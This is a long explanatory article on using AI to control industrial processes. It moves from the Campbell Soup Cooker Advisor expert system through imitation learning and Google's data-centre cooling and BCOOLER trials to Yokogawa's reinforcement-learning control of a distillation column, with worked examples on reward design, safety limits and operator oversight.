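Mining, which in these statistics includes oil and gas extraction, ran at 87.5 percent of capacity in September, above its long-run average of 85.2 percent. Mining producers have less idle equipment and may find it easier to sell a little more from each site, so oil and gas companies could be better customers than the average factory for a product that raises throughput. Factories short of orders would gain more from savings on material and energy.

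These figures are provisional, as the Federal Reserve (2026) plans to revise them using the Census Bureau's plant survey through the end of 2025 and new annual data on manufacturing. Any success by companies like Lumaril would also be slow to show up in the monthly figures. For industries that account for 44 percent of the value added in the index, the Fed estimates output from production workers' hours, using past relationships between the two. If software let the same crew make 5 percent more in the same hours, most of the gain might not appear in the monthly index for such an industry until annual data arrived.

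### What Lumaril has not published

Lumaril has not published measured gains from any plant, or a baseline (an estimate of output without the software) to compare them with. It also has not said whether its customers have gained mainly in throughput, yield or energy use.

Lumaril hasn't disclosed its revenue, the number of plants that use its software, or how many of them pay for it. Arrakis has said a little more about its results. The Next Web's *Arrakis emerges from stealth with $38 million to bring AI to factories* reports that one Arrakis client shortened its procurement cycle by 90 percent. The figure comes from Arrakis itself and concerns purchasing, where a faster cycle doesn't put any equipment at risk, but it gives a prospective buyer a specific result to ask about.

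An engineer would want to know whether each plant gets its own model or shares one with other customers, how much historical data the model needs, and how it handles conditions that are not in that data. A recycler that had processed film for years would face such conditions as soon as it started accepting bumpers.

Lumaril also hasn't said who approves a change. The software could send every new set point to an operator for confirmation, apply small changes itself and send only large ones for confirmation, or run unattended. For control logic, a customer would need to know who tests an edit, whether the line stops while the new program loads, and how staff restore the old one. Both named customers would also need to know whether the PLC keeps the last set points it received or returns to the operators' settings if the connection to the software fails halfway through a batch.

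## How Campbell Soup recorded a retiring operator's knowledge

In 1985, four decades before Lumaril promised to learn from a plant's best operators, Campbell Soup developed a program to preserve the skill of Aldo Cimino, who was retiring after 44 years, as Oravec recounts in *Canning Knowledge*. Cimino was an expert on the cookers that sterilize soup in its cans. Campbell reportedly wanted the program to replace him, and did not use the project to train apprentices.

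The program was an expert system, which is software that gives advice on a narrow subject by applying rules obtained from experts. Getting those rules is difficult because much of an operator's skill is tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not written down and may find hard to explain. Campbell relied on interviewing its operator. A plant today can instead train a model on records of what its operators did, so they don't have to explain their skill, but this causes problems that an interview would not.

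### The Cooker Advisor

A cooker heats sealed cans long enough to kill bacteria, then cools them. Too little heat can leave the soup unsafe, and too much ruins its texture. Large canneries often use hydrostatic cookers, towers in which a chain carries the cans down through a column of water into pressurized steam, then up through a second column and out. The weight of the water keeps the steam in. At 121 degrees Celsius, a common sterilizing temperature, the columns have to be roughly 11 meters tall. Thousands of cans may be inside at once, so a single fault can spoil many of them.

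Accounts differ on what the program did. Oravec writes that it gauged how long to cook Campbell's products. The Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*, a file of exhibit texts and trade articles from the mid-1980s, describes a "Cooker Advisor" that diagnosed malfunctions. The museum's version is more likely to be right about the main task, because it includes a rule from the program about a faulty valve.

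Texas Instruments helped Campbell build the Cooker Advisor, using its own commercial tool for writing expert systems, Personal Consultant. The museum's file also contains the August 1986 issue of *Expert Systems Strategies*, a newsletter edited by Paul Harmon, which lists the Cooker Advisor among 138 expert systems in commercial use. Harmon put it in his smallest size class, 50 to 500 rules. (His list calls the cookers "electrostatic", almost certainly a slip for hydrostatic.)

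Putting the Cooker Advisor into use was an achievement. Harmon cites a survey of Fortune 500 companies from the same year that found about 140 expert systems, only 20 percent of which were in use. But Harmon's list doesn't show how often the Cooker Advisor found the right fault, or how many hours of stoppage it prevented.

### Turning advice into a rule

Suppose an expert tells an interviewer: "When the cooling spray is at the wrong temperature, I check the air going into the controller and the air coming out. If they're both fine and the valve still hasn't opened, it's the valve." In plain words, the rule in the museum's file runs as follows:

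```
IF    a temperature is wrong
AND   it is the temperature of the intermediate cooling spray
AND   the controller's incoming and outgoing air signals are right
AND   the control valve has not opened
THEN  the valve is faulty
```

The quotation is invented, and the rule may not have been Cimino's, since Oravec calls him one of the experts on the project. The reasoning follows the control loop, which used air pressure to carry its signals, from one end to the other. A correct incoming signal suggests that the sensor works, and a correct outgoing signal suggests that the controller is responding correctly. The valve comes next, and if it hasn't moved, it is the most likely cause of the problem. A blocked air line between the controller and the valve would look much the same, and the original rule sensibly ends by advising the operator to check the instrumentation and the air signal.

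The Cooker Advisor used backward chaining, a method that starts with a possible conclusion, such as a faulty valve, and checks the conditions that would support it. The program might first ask which temperature was wrong. If the operator answered that the steam was too cold, it would drop the cooling-spray rule and move on to one about steam, without asking about a valve that no longer mattered.

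Texas Instruments demonstrated Personal Consultant on television in early 1986, according to the blog post *Computer Chronicles Revisited 55*. The software asked a series of questions about a car and then gave a diagnosis. The show's co-host, Gary Kildall, asked how this differed from a list of yes-or-no questions with the answers entered beforehand. Harry Tennant of Texas Instruments replied that people programmed it by entering separate rules, which the computer chained together. For example, the computer might use one rule to infer from two gauge readings that a controller is working, then use that conclusion in a dozen other rules. An engineer can add a rule about a new pump without redrawing a tree of questions.

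The cooling-spray rule also shows how easily an interviewer can miss something. As printed, it doesn't specify whether the spray is too warm or too cold. If the valve supplies cold water and the spray is already too cold, the valve should be closed, and the rule would wrongly diagnose a fault in it. An experienced operator would know this but probably wouldn't think to mention it. The full program may have handled the case elsewhere, but only if someone noticed the gap.

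Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, found this weakness in systems of the period generally. Each system handled a single task, and its rules often omitted the limits of the knowledge they contained. Such a program would not warn a new hire that a fault lay outside its rules.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, appeared on the same broadcast and doubted that rules could capture expertise at all. He argued that beginners follow rules, while experts recognize a situation as similar to an earlier one and do what worked then. He estimated that expert systems reached 80 or 90 percent of an expert's performance and preferred to call them "competent systems".

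That was his estimate, not a measurement, and the remaining faults could cause most of the lost time. Suppose a cannery has 100 cooker faults a year. A program diagnoses 85 that would each have stopped the cooker for 20 minutes, but fails on 15 unusual ones that each stop it for five hours. The program handles 85 percent of the faults, but those would have caused only 27 percent of the lost time. If the company had been calling Cimino mostly for the unusual faults, it would still need him.

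### After the expert leaves

Engineers have to update the rules when a plant changes. If Campbell replaced its air-driven controllers with electronic ones, an engineer would have to rewrite every rule that mentioned an air signal. Cimino would have retired by then, and an engineer who had never run a cooker would have trouble telling which old rules still applied.

Difficulty with this kind of upkeep seems to have ended many expert systems. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, found that many early systems were short-lived, usually without having failed technically or economically. The most important causes were managerial: users didn't accept a system, its developers left, nobody arranged the move from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted. *AI memories*, a commentator's post on the blog Software Memories, puts more weight on the technology, including the difficulty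 of debugging and maintaining a collection of rules. The two explanations are compatible, since rules that are hard to maintain make a company more dependent on the few people who understand them.

Du Pont spread that dependence more widely. According to Harmon, the company's AI group gave employees simple tools and helped them write small expert systems for their own work. By August 1986, Du Pont had about 20 in use and was adding four or five a month. The employee who wrote a system often still did the job it covered and could correct a rule when the job changed.

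*Expert Systems and Knowledge-Based Engineering (1984-1991)* (Oravec, 2014) uses the Campbell program as a case study of an era when developers tried to distill the know-how of individual experts, and contrasts it with later, more collaborative approaches. The criticism matters in a factory because the program, unlike an apprentice who had worked beside Cimino for two years, could not ask him why he did things or keep learning after he left. Copies of the program could, however, run in several plants at once.

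A language model can now draft rules from a recorded interview in minutes, but someone who knows the cooker still has to catch problems such as a rule that works only when the spray is too warm.

### Learning from recorded actions

Imitation learning, in its simplest form, trains a model to predict what an operator did, given the plant's readings at the time. The training data come from the historian, which may hold years of readings alongside the settings the operators chose. Lumaril's emphasis on deep learning and event records suggests that its software learns at least partly this way. Training looks for the model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

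(1/N) · Σ (uᵢ − g(xᵢ))²

N is the number of recorded moments. For each moment i, xᵢ stands for the readings, uᵢ for the setting the operator chose, and g(xᵢ) for the setting the model predicts. Training picks the model whose predictions are closest, on average, to the operator's choices, and large misses count much more than small ones.

Say an operator ran an extruder's screw at 60, 55 and 45 turns a minute on three occasions. Model A predicts 58, 55 and 48, so its squared errors are 4, 0 and 9, which average 4.3. Model B predicts 60, 50 and 45, so its squared errors are 0, 25 and 0, which average 8.3. Training would select model A even if 50 turns would have made better pellets than the operator's 55, because the formula doesn't include pellet quality.

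This approach can learn skills that an operator can't describe. Someone who slows the screw just before the melt goes bad may not be able to explain the timing, but if the cause shows up in the readings, a model can learn the pattern.

### Drifting into unfamiliar conditions

A good operator's records contain few examples of trouble. If the operator always keeps the plastic between 205 and 215 degrees, the records don't show what to do at 220. When a model trained on those records runs the machine, it may set the screw slightly too fast, and friction warms the plastic to 217. The model has no examples at that temperature, so its next setting is likely to be worse, and the plastic gets hotter still.

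The errors can build up surprisingly fast. Let ε be the chance that the model makes a wrong choice in familiar conditions, and T the number of choices in a shift. If the model recovers at once from every error, the expected number of wrong choices is εT. In the worst case, it never recovers from the first one, and the expected number is the sum, over each choice t from 1 to T, of the chance that an error has happened by then:

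Σ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ]

With ε at 1 percent and 20 choices, the model that recovers makes 0.2 wrong choices on average, and the one that doesn't makes about 2. Over 40 choices, the first figure doubles to 0.4 and the second more than triples to 7.2. A real line would usually fall between the two, because limits in the control logic and an attentive operator would stop some of the drift.

Engineers can reduce the problem by letting the model act in a simulator or under supervision, asking an expert what they would have done in the situations it gets into, and retraining it with those answers added. This has to happen while the expert still works there, because afterward the company will have the old records but nobody to answer questions about conditions the expert always avoided.

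### What the records leave out

If no sensor picks up a cue that an operator acts on, the historian will show two different settings for what appear to be identical conditions. In the earlier example, operators run dry scrap at 60 turns and damp scrap at 45. If the plant gets equal amounts of each, a model that can't tell them apart minimizes its squared error by predicting the average, 52.5 turns, which is too slow for the dry scrap and too fast for the damp.

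An interviewer could have found the missing cue by asking the operator why the speed changed. Campbell's rule depends on a similar cue, because somebody has to know whether the valve has opened. A plant without a position sensor on the valve would have no record of this.

A historian also contains far more records of an operator leaving a setting alone than of changing it. If an operator changes the speed four times in a 12-hour shift recorded once a minute, a model that always repeats the previous speed will match 716 of the 720 records, an accuracy of 99.4 percent, while missing all four changes. A buyer should therefore ask how well the model predicts changes, which event records can help isolate.

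### Good operators and good material

A plant that wants to copy its best operator has to work out who that is. Yield seems an obvious measure, but it depends on the material as well as the operator. In this invented example, two operators at a recycler each complete 100 runs of equal size:

| | Yield on clean scrap | Yield on dirty scrap | Overall yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day operator | 95% (80 runs) | 85% (20 runs) | 93.0% |
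| Night operator | 97% (20 runs) | 88% (80 runs) | 89.8% |

The night operator gets a higher yield from each kind of scrap but a lower yield overall, because most of the dirty scrap arrives at night. The plant's overall yield is 91.4 percent. Using the day operator's methods on every run would lower it to 90 percent, while using the night operator's would raise it to 92.5 percent.

Training only on the highest-yield runs, regardless of operator, doesn't solve this. If all runs with the same operator and the same kind of scrap had equal yields, the top half of the 200 runs would be the 100 clean ones. The model would have no examples of dirty scrap, and it would learn mostly the day operator's weaker methods, because that operator ran 80 of the 100.

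The plant could avoid the error by recording the type of scrap and comparing operators only on similar loads. Swapping the two operators' shifts for a few weeks would be better, because it would also even out unrecorded differences, such as a cooler building at night.

### Doing better than the best operator

A model that perfectly imitates one operator chooses the same settings and gets the same results. A model can lift weaker shifts to that level, and it might do slightly better than any one person because it doesn't get tired, or because it can use one operator's methods for film and another's for bumpers. But its training wouldn't lead it to a better setting that nobody had tried, since any departure from the operators' choices counts as an error.

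To go further, the software needs a measure of success, such as kilograms of good pellets per hour, and a way to find out how untried settings affect it. Suppose a line would make the most good product at 64 turns a minute, but its operators have always stayed between 45 and 60. A model fitted to their records could only extrapolate to 64. It might predict a gain there, but the records can't rule out that the plastic would start to overheat at 62.

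A careful plant manager would test 60 and 62 turns on alternating loads of the same scrap, and try 64 only if 62 produced more good product. Comparing measured results across many combinations of settings is largely calculation, and even Dreyfus accepted that computers could beat people at what he called the calculating kind of expertise.

The tests also need limits, which an experienced operator can help set. Someone who has run the line for thirty years may remember that the melt began to smoke one day when the line ran at 66 turns, even if the data historian was installed ten years later and has no record of it.

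## How Google moved from AI advice to AI control of cooling

Google had its AI look for settings that would reduce the energy its data centers use for cooling, instead of training it to imitate operators. In 2016 the AI recommended settings to the staff, and by 2018 it was adjusting the equipment itself.

### From advice to direct control

Fans and cold water carry heat away from the servers. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, cool the water again, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The settings affect one another, as they do on an extruder. For example, running a tower harder uses more power, but it gives the chillers colder water to release their heat into, so the chillers use less power.

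DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on temperatures, pump speeds, set points and other readings that thousands of sensors had already collected. Some networks predicted energy efficiency, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the program could avoid recommending changes that would break an operating limit. The team turned the recommendations on and off at one live data center and reported that cooling used 40 percent less energy with them on.

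The effect on the whole site was much smaller. Overhead, the energy that doesn't go to the computers, fell by 15 percent. If a site uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units its computers use, that cut saves 1.8 units out of 112, or about 1.6 percent of the site's energy.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators prompted the move to direct control. The AI's advice had taught them some useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but following it took too much effort. The later system made a decision every five minutes, and at that pace an operator would have to review 288 recommendations a day.

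Google gave AI direct control of cooling in several data centers. Energy savings averaged 12 percent at launch and about 30 percent nine months later, compared with the sites' performance before AI control. Google restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for reliability.

### One control cycle

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a cycle of this kind in detail. The system, BCOOLER, ran chillers in commercial buildings using a core algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centers.

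Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads the sensors and fills short gaps with recent values. It then generates up to about 100,000 combinations of settings, all within fixed limits. Ten neural networks predict each combination's effects over the next 15 minutes, including the plant's energy use and the temperature of the supply water. The networks start from different random values, so their predictions tend to differ most for situations that are rare in their training data. BCOOLER uses the spread of the predictions to measure uncertainty.

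Both of its main rules treat uncertainty as a cost:

keep a combination only if μc + σc ≤ limit

of those left, choose the one with the lowest μE + σE

Here μc is the average prediction for a reading that has an upper limit, μE is the average prediction for energy use, and each σ is the spread of the corresponding predictions. In this invented example, the supply water must stay at or below 7 degrees Celsius:

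| Settings | Predicted power (kW) | Hottest supply water (°C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 ± 5 | 6.2 ± 0.2 | Allowed, with a score of 505 |
| B | 470 ± 10 | 6.8 ± 0.4 | Discarded, because 7.2 is over the limit |
| C | 460 ± 40 | 6.5 ± 0.3 | Allowed, with a score of 500 |
| D | 480 ± 8 | 6.6 ± 0.2 | Chosen, with a score of 488 |

Setting C has the lowest predicted power, but the networks disagree about it too much.

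BCOOLER sends the settings it chooses to the building's control system, which runs separate safety checks and can change them before they reach the equipment. Google's data centers also have two layers of checks. The cloud software checks each action against limits that the operators wrote, and the local controls then check it against their own limits.

Each building already had a program of fixed rules for starting machines and choosing set points, and that program controlled the cooling by default. BCOOLER took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the fixed rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or couldn't find any permitted settings. Staff could also turn it off whenever they were uncomfortable with its choices, and a person had to flip the switch again before it could resume.

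### Model predictive control

Model predictive control uses a model of the equipment to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then makes a new plan from fresh readings. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, used it to regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of exploration. Their controller set the fans and water valves of dozens of air handling units, which blow air over pipes of cold water. Its model has this form:

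x[t] = Σ Aₖ·x[t−k] + Σ Bₖ·u[t−k] + C·d[t−1]

Here x[t] is the set of readings at time t, u is the fan and valve settings, and d is the conditions the controller can't change, such as the load on the servers. Each step lasts 30 seconds, and the sums cover the last five steps. The program learns the numbers in A, B and C from data. It then looks for the series of settings that minimizes a penalty for missing the targets plus a penalty for using more air and water than the minimum.

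In an invented example, a fan running at 50 percent speed holds an aisle of servers at a steady temperature. Each additional 10 percentage points of speed cools the aisle by 0.1 degrees per step, and the fan's speed can change by at most 10 points per step. The aisle is at 25.0 degrees and the target is 24.6. The controller plans speeds of 60, 70, 60 and 50 percent, which should bring the aisle to 24.9, 24.7, 24.6 and 24.6 degrees. It sends only the first command. If the servers get busier and the aisle is still at 25.0 degrees half a minute later, the controller bases its next plan on that temperature.

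The existing PID controllers each ran one air handling unit, so some units could be running at low load while others ran at full capacity. The new controller planned for all the units together.

The program collected its data by changing every fan and valve by small random amounts, within a safe range, for three hours. Lazic and colleagues also trained a model on a week of records from the PID controllers, 56 times as much data. In comparable conditions, the controller using this model scored 7 percent worse on their measure of cost. The PID controllers had kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed number of degrees above the incoming water, so a model could learn that relationship without learning what the valve did. The data in a factory's historian may have the same weakness if operators rarely change a setting.

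The researchers ran their controller for one day and compared it with a week of PID control. They estimated that it could save about 9 percent of the cost of cooling the server floor, but said a precise figure would need longer tests. PID control cost less when the incoming water was cool and the servers were less busy.

### Reinforcement learning in two buildings

In reinforcement learning, software takes actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns to choose actions that raise the total reward over time. BCOOLER's reward was the negative of the energy the chiller plant used in each five-minute step, so lower energy use meant a higher reward. BCOOLER retrained its networks every day on the latest results.

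The system also experimented in 5 percent of cycles, or about 14 times a day. In those cycles it counted uncertainty in a setting's favor and picked at random among the allowed settings, with lower-scoring settings more likely to be picked. In the table above, setting C would then score 460 − 40 = 420 and D would score 472, so C would be the likelier choice. If C worked, the networks would learn about an option that the ordinary rule would have kept rejecting.

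The two methods overlap, and Lazic and colleagues describe their system as a form of reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies BCOOLER as reinforcement learning but does not classify Google's data center system that way without confirmation from a public primary source. For a plant manager, whether the software experiments on live equipment is more important than the label.

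Google and DeepMind tested BCOOLER with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. The two test sites were a chiller plant that cooled several buildings on a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. During each three-month test, BCOOLER and Trane's ordinary program controlled the cooling on alternate days. The researchers excluded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

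BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy than the ordinary program on the campus and 13 percent less in the mixed-use building. It broke the limits on temperatures and other readings about as often. These tests are much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but they covered only two sites, and neither ran for a full year.

### What made the trials difficult

The ordinary program had left less than a year of records, and many settings never changed in that time. Early versions of BCOOLER's model learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load without using the settings, so they were useless for choosing a setting. A standard accuracy score didn't reveal the fault.

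The team therefore wrote tests based on what engineers knew. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts), but less at 800 tons. A usable model had to predict such differences. The team also cut the model's inputs from 176 available measurements to 50. The model still failed to learn some relationships until the team trained it only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though the ordinary program had produced about ten times as much data.

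Writing down the limits was also hard. BCOOLER had to stay within 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the resulting readings. Building managers could easily recognize a bad situation, but they had never had to list every one in advance. Some limits conflicted and left BCOOLER with no permitted settings. Others prohibited actions that the ordinary program took routinely. Engineers found these mistakes by comparing the two programs' decisions, then worked with Trane to correct the list.

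Some decisions also had consequences beyond the 15 minutes that BCOOLER could predict. A chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off safely meant forecasting the load for that long. The team used hand-written rules for that decision instead.

BCOOLER adapted to at least one sensor fault. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 degrees Fahrenheit higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 degrees. BCOOLER learned that it could set the chiller to 47 and still meet the limit. But if a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting could produce water that was 2 degrees too warm until the software adapted.

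Luo and colleagues conclude that no standard algorithm would have worked without major changes, and that many of those changes required expertise in cooling. A startup selling similar software to factories may have to do comparable work for each new kind of plant.

### Why Google's own savings were larger

Google's 30 percent saving and the 9 to 13 percent saving in the buildings come from different comparisons. Google compared its data centers with their own past performance, using the energy used per ton of cooling. That measure adjusts for the amount of cooling but not necessarily for the weather or for repairs made in the meantime. One Google operator credited the AI with using winter conditions to make colder water, so the season probably affected the saving.

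Trane's program was also a stronger baseline than an average building's controls would be, because engineers had retuned it to prepare the sites for AI. If a plant used 110 units of energy, retuning cut that to 100, and AI cut it to 91, the AI would have saved 9 percent compared with the retuned program. Comparing the plant's energy use before retuning with its use under AI would show a 17 percent saving.

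The buildings were also harder to run. Their cooling load changes as people come and go, while a data center's is fairly steady, and BCOOLER had to coordinate several chillers under many more limits. BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high loads, probably because there are few ways to adjust machines running near full capacity. Google also had more time to learn, having begun applying machine learning to its data centers two years before the 2016 announcement. BCOOLER collected only about 300 data points a day over three months.

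The published results don't show how much each difference contributed. They also don't establish that direct control saves less than advice, because the 40 percent came from switching the advice on and off at one site, while the 30 percent was an average for a system with narrower limits. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may be of little use in predicting what another operator can achieve.

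### Deployments up to 2026

Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports that the company's data centers averaged 9 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing energy in 2025, compared with 54 in an industry survey. Google's average also reflects the design of the buildings and their power systems, so it doesn't show how much AI control contributes. Eliminating all the overhead would cut the data centers' total energy use by only about 8 percent, which limits what AI can still save there. A typical site has six times as much overhead to reduce.

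Elsewhere, AI control of cooling has spread more slowly than the early results might suggest. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026), a competition proposal with co-authors from Google, says wide adoption of optimized heating and cooling control "remains elusive" because most controllers work well only in the building they were developed for. Entrants would have to write a single program that can run six simulated buildings it has never seen, in unfamiliar climates.

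Some new products don't control equipment. In October 2026, Aligned Data Centers agreed to use software called Prism across its sites. Salivio (2026), in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations*, describes it as a read-only layer that looks for early signs of faults and answers operators' questions. The chief executive of Phaidra, which makes Prism, is Jim Gao, almost certainly the Jim Gao who co-wrote Google's 2018 announcement. The contract shows that a company with that background also sees a market for software that doesn't change settings. But one contract doesn't show that customers reject direct control, particularly since finding faults is a different job from choosing set points.

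Other developers are testing control software without letting it act. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning system for hotels that runs in shadow mode on 104 cooling units. The system calculates and records a valve position every five minutes while the existing controls keep running the valves. Shadow mode can reveal strange choices before they do damage, but it can't measure savings because nobody sees how the building would have responded to the system's settings. The developers say only an active trial can show whether their system beats the existing controls.

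### What carries over to a factory

The control cycle would work much the same way on an extruder, with the AI choosing set points for the existing PLC and its PID loops. The BCOOLER trials also suggest starting with the ordinary program in charge by default and a switch that only a person can turn back on.

That protection depends on leaving the ordinary program intact. BCOOLER chose set points and turned equipment on and off, but it did not rewrite that program. Lumaril's website describes software that also edits control logic. Such edits could damage the program the plant would need if the AI failed. A plant that allows them should keep a tested copy of the old program where the AI can't change it.

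Returning to ordinary control is also harder when materials change. A building's rules can respond to the current weather and load. On a recycling line, an operator may have chosen the last settings for farm film, and the line may be running car bumpers when the AI fails. The plant would need safe settings for each material and a reliable way to identify the material in the machine.

Saving energy is an unusually convenient goal because a meter can report energy use every five minutes. Cooling has to meet other requirements too, but sensors can check most of them just as quickly. Measuring the quality of plastic pellets, by contrast, may require a laboratory test. If the result takes four hours, software that acts every five minutes will make 48 decisions before it receives feedback on the first, and a line that makes 480 kilograms an hour will have produced almost two tonnes.

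A factory that rewarded its AI only for saving energy could easily lose money. In an invented example, a film line draws 150 kilowatts and takes in 500 kilograms of plastic an hour. If electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, cutting the line's power by 10 percent saves $1.50 an hour. But if the cut also lowers yield by one percentage point, the line loses 5 kilograms of good film an hour, worth $7.50 at $1.50 a kilogram.

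The hotel developers avoided a similar problem by giving their software no bonus for using less energy than a target, because it could have earned the bonus by closing a valve and letting the rooms become uncomfortable. A production line's reward would have to count good product, wasted material and energy together, and people would have to decide how much weight to give each.

Experiments also cost more in a factory. A poor choice by BCOOLER might waste some electricity for a few minutes, while a poor screw speed can produce film that the plant can't sell. A recycler that can remelt its rejects can experiment more easily than a film maker with a customer waiting. Either would learn faster with an instrument that measures quality on the line, such as a thickness gauge, because the software could stop a bad trial within minutes.

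## How AI ran a distillation column at ENEOS Materials

For 35 days in early 2022, reinforcement learning software from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, controlled part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. A mistake could spoil the product as well as waste energy. The plant belonged to JSR, whose synthetic rubber business became ENEOS Materials that April. The software was still running at the plant in 2026.

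### Two valves and a liquid level

The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and purifies it in a distillation column, a tall tower that separates liquids by boiling point. Heat at the bottom boils the mixture. As the vapor rises, it becomes richer in the substances with lower boiling points, while the liquid running down becomes richer in those with higher ones. Butadiene is hard to separate from the substances mixed with it because their boiling points are similar.

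The column ran on waste heat, topped up with steam. Operators wanted to use as much waste heat as possible, because steam costs money. They also had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level, because swings could make the butadiene impure. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they had tried and failed to automate the job with the plant's distributed control system (which does the work of many PLCs) and with advanced process control (which uses a mathematical model to choose set points for PID loops). Yokogawa (2022) says that PID loops cope badly with several disturbances at once, and that advanced process control copes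 badly with rapid vaporization and large changes in raw materials.

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, says the company looked for a process that still needed frequent manual changes and left the loops that already worked alone. The column was therefore one of the more promising places in the plant for an improvement.

At Yokkaichi, the AI set the openings of the two valves directly, without a PID loop in between, whereas BCOOLER chose set points for other controls to hold. The companies say the AI had to balance liquid level, product quality and waste heat, but they don't list the sensors it read.

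### How the algorithm learns from few trials

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), in 2018. Reinforcement learning often needs a huge number of trials, and each part of the algorithm's name refers to a way of reducing that number.

Dynamic policy programming limits how much each round of learning can change the policy, the rule for choosing actions. In simplified form:

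new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η·Q)

Q is the current estimate of the total future reward from an action, and η controls the size of the change. Suppose a valve can close, hold or open, each with a probability of one-third, and a few readings put Q at 0 for closing, 0 for holding and 2 for opening. With η at 0.5, the probability of opening rises to 58 percent and the other two fall to 21 percent each. A method that always picked the action with the highest Q would open the valve every time, and would need more trials to recover if the readings were misleading.

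A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two situations are. The software uses it to estimate the value of a new situation from similar ones. For example, if it has data from when the column was 48 and 52 percent full, it can reasonably estimate the value at 50 percent.

The factorial part splits a large decision into smaller ones. Ten valves with five possible moves each have almost 9.8 million combinations, but only 50 individual moves. With two valves, the reduction is only from 25 to 10, so this part matters more in larger units. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) tested a related algorithm on a simulated chemical plant. The algorithm learned a stable policy without a model of the process, and performed about as well as an advanced controller that had one.

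Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, tried the method without the factorial part on real equipment, a training rig with three water tanks. Water enters the top tank and drains through the other two, and the controller has to keep the bottom tank 30 percent full by moving one valve. Every two seconds, the software could move the valve by 1 or 3 percentage points in either direction, or leave it alone. Its reward for each step was:

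R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

L is the level in the bottom tank, so the reward is 3 at the target and 2 at a level of 20 or 40 percent. The software trained for 30 trials of 200 steps, which took about four hours. It could then bring an empty tank to a stable level in 82 seconds, compared with 208 for a PID controller.

The PID controller was slow because it overshot the target, which is common with the 1942 tuning method the researchers used. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Once stable, the PID controller was more accurate, averaging 29.96 percent against the AI's 31.36. The AI couldn't hold the level reliably when it read the sensors once per step instead of four times.

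Engineers also have to choose the learning algorithm's own parameters. Yokogawa and Nara researchers designed another algorithm to reduce this burden. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which is meant to keep improving even when those parameters are poorly chosen.

### From the simulator to the valves

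For the Yokkaichi column, Yokogawa built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the AI there so that its mistakes couldn't spoil any butadiene. Engineers then tested the trained model on past operating data to see whether its choices were stable and how it handled problems. They repeated the check with live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the model's behavior was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, the team retrained it.

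In the next stage, called advisory mode, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations for six months and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. This showed how the column responded to the AI's choices, while past data only covered its response to the operators' own.

Sakura's principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." When the AI took direct control, fixed rules limited what it could do, and the existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed on. Operators could stop the AI and return to conventional control.

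Enforcing limits outside the AI is important because reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the AI will respect them. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) says that hard constraints remain a major challenge in process control. Penalizing violations in the reward can make them rare, but a fixed rule can block a forbidden valve position every time.

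The AI had been reviewed for six months, but during the 35 days operators still phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Staff later said they could learn new techniques from watching it.

### What the companies measured

The test ran from January 17 to February 21, 2022, a total of 840 hours. After a maintenance shutdown, the AI resumed control, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. The reported results rest on different kinds of evidence:

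| Reported result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 840 hours without a manual takeover | The plant's operating record |
| No product outside specification in those hours | Product quality, with no defect rate for manual control |
| Stable control through a year of weather | Operation while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C |
| 40 percent less steam | A comparison with earlier manual control |
| Less work and stress for operators | Company statements, with no hours or survey results |

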